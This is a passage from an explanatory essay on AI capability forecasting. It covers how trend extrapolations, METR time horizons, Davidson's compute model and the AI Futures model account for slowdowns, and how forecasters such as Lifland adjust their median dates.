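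Forecasts that include intermediate levels make it possible to find mistakes early. Von Foerster's equation gave a population for every year before 2026, so people could test it without waiting until November 2026. Cotra's time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was also useful because she had reason to revise it within two months.

Uncertainty about how long a trend will last matters more when the capability level being forecast is further away. Suppose a job requires a time horizon eight times the present one, and horizons double every four months. The trend then has to last another year, and Alexander's default gives that an 88% chance. If the job requires a horizon 4,096 times as long as the present one, the trend has to last four years, and the chance falls to 64%. These figures leave out the possibility that AI reaches the level later, after progress has slowed.

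### How do current forecasts allow for a slowdown?

A simple approach is to assume that one input slows and calculate the delay. Whitfill and colleagues did this with OpenAI's spending projections. Their result is easy to interpret, but it covers only the slowdown they assumed.

Forecasts of inputs can also be too low. Tom Davidson built a model that uses growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to predict when human-level AI will arrive. His original settings gave 2040, but both inputs then grew faster than he had expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, with the newer figures, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

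The AI Futures model, from December 2025, includes limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, which can bend METR's trend downwards, and automated AI research, which can bend it upwards. The forecasters run the model many times with different settings to produce a range of dates instead of a single curve. Some runs lead to superintelligence within months of full research automation, while in others the feedback dies out and further progress requires more computing power.

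The forecasters then adjust the model's results by judgement. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. He had made a similar adjustment to the team's previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. The new model's dates are three to five years later than the old one's, mostly because the team changed how it represents automated research. New evidence about AI had a smaller effect.

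Daniel Kokotajlo was unsure whether to adjust the dates at all. His intuition was that full automation of coding was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because researchers have overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. He makes exceptions for claims about two abilities: continuing to learn after training and learning from small amounts of data. He thinks either could be a real obstacle, but that AI could also match people at both within a few years.

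In a forecast like Lifland's, the possibility of a long slowdown appears in the late dates. He gives a 10% chance that AI fully automates coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The first date is five years before the median, and the last is more than fifty years after it. Reporting only the median would leave out most of what Lifland believes about a plateau.
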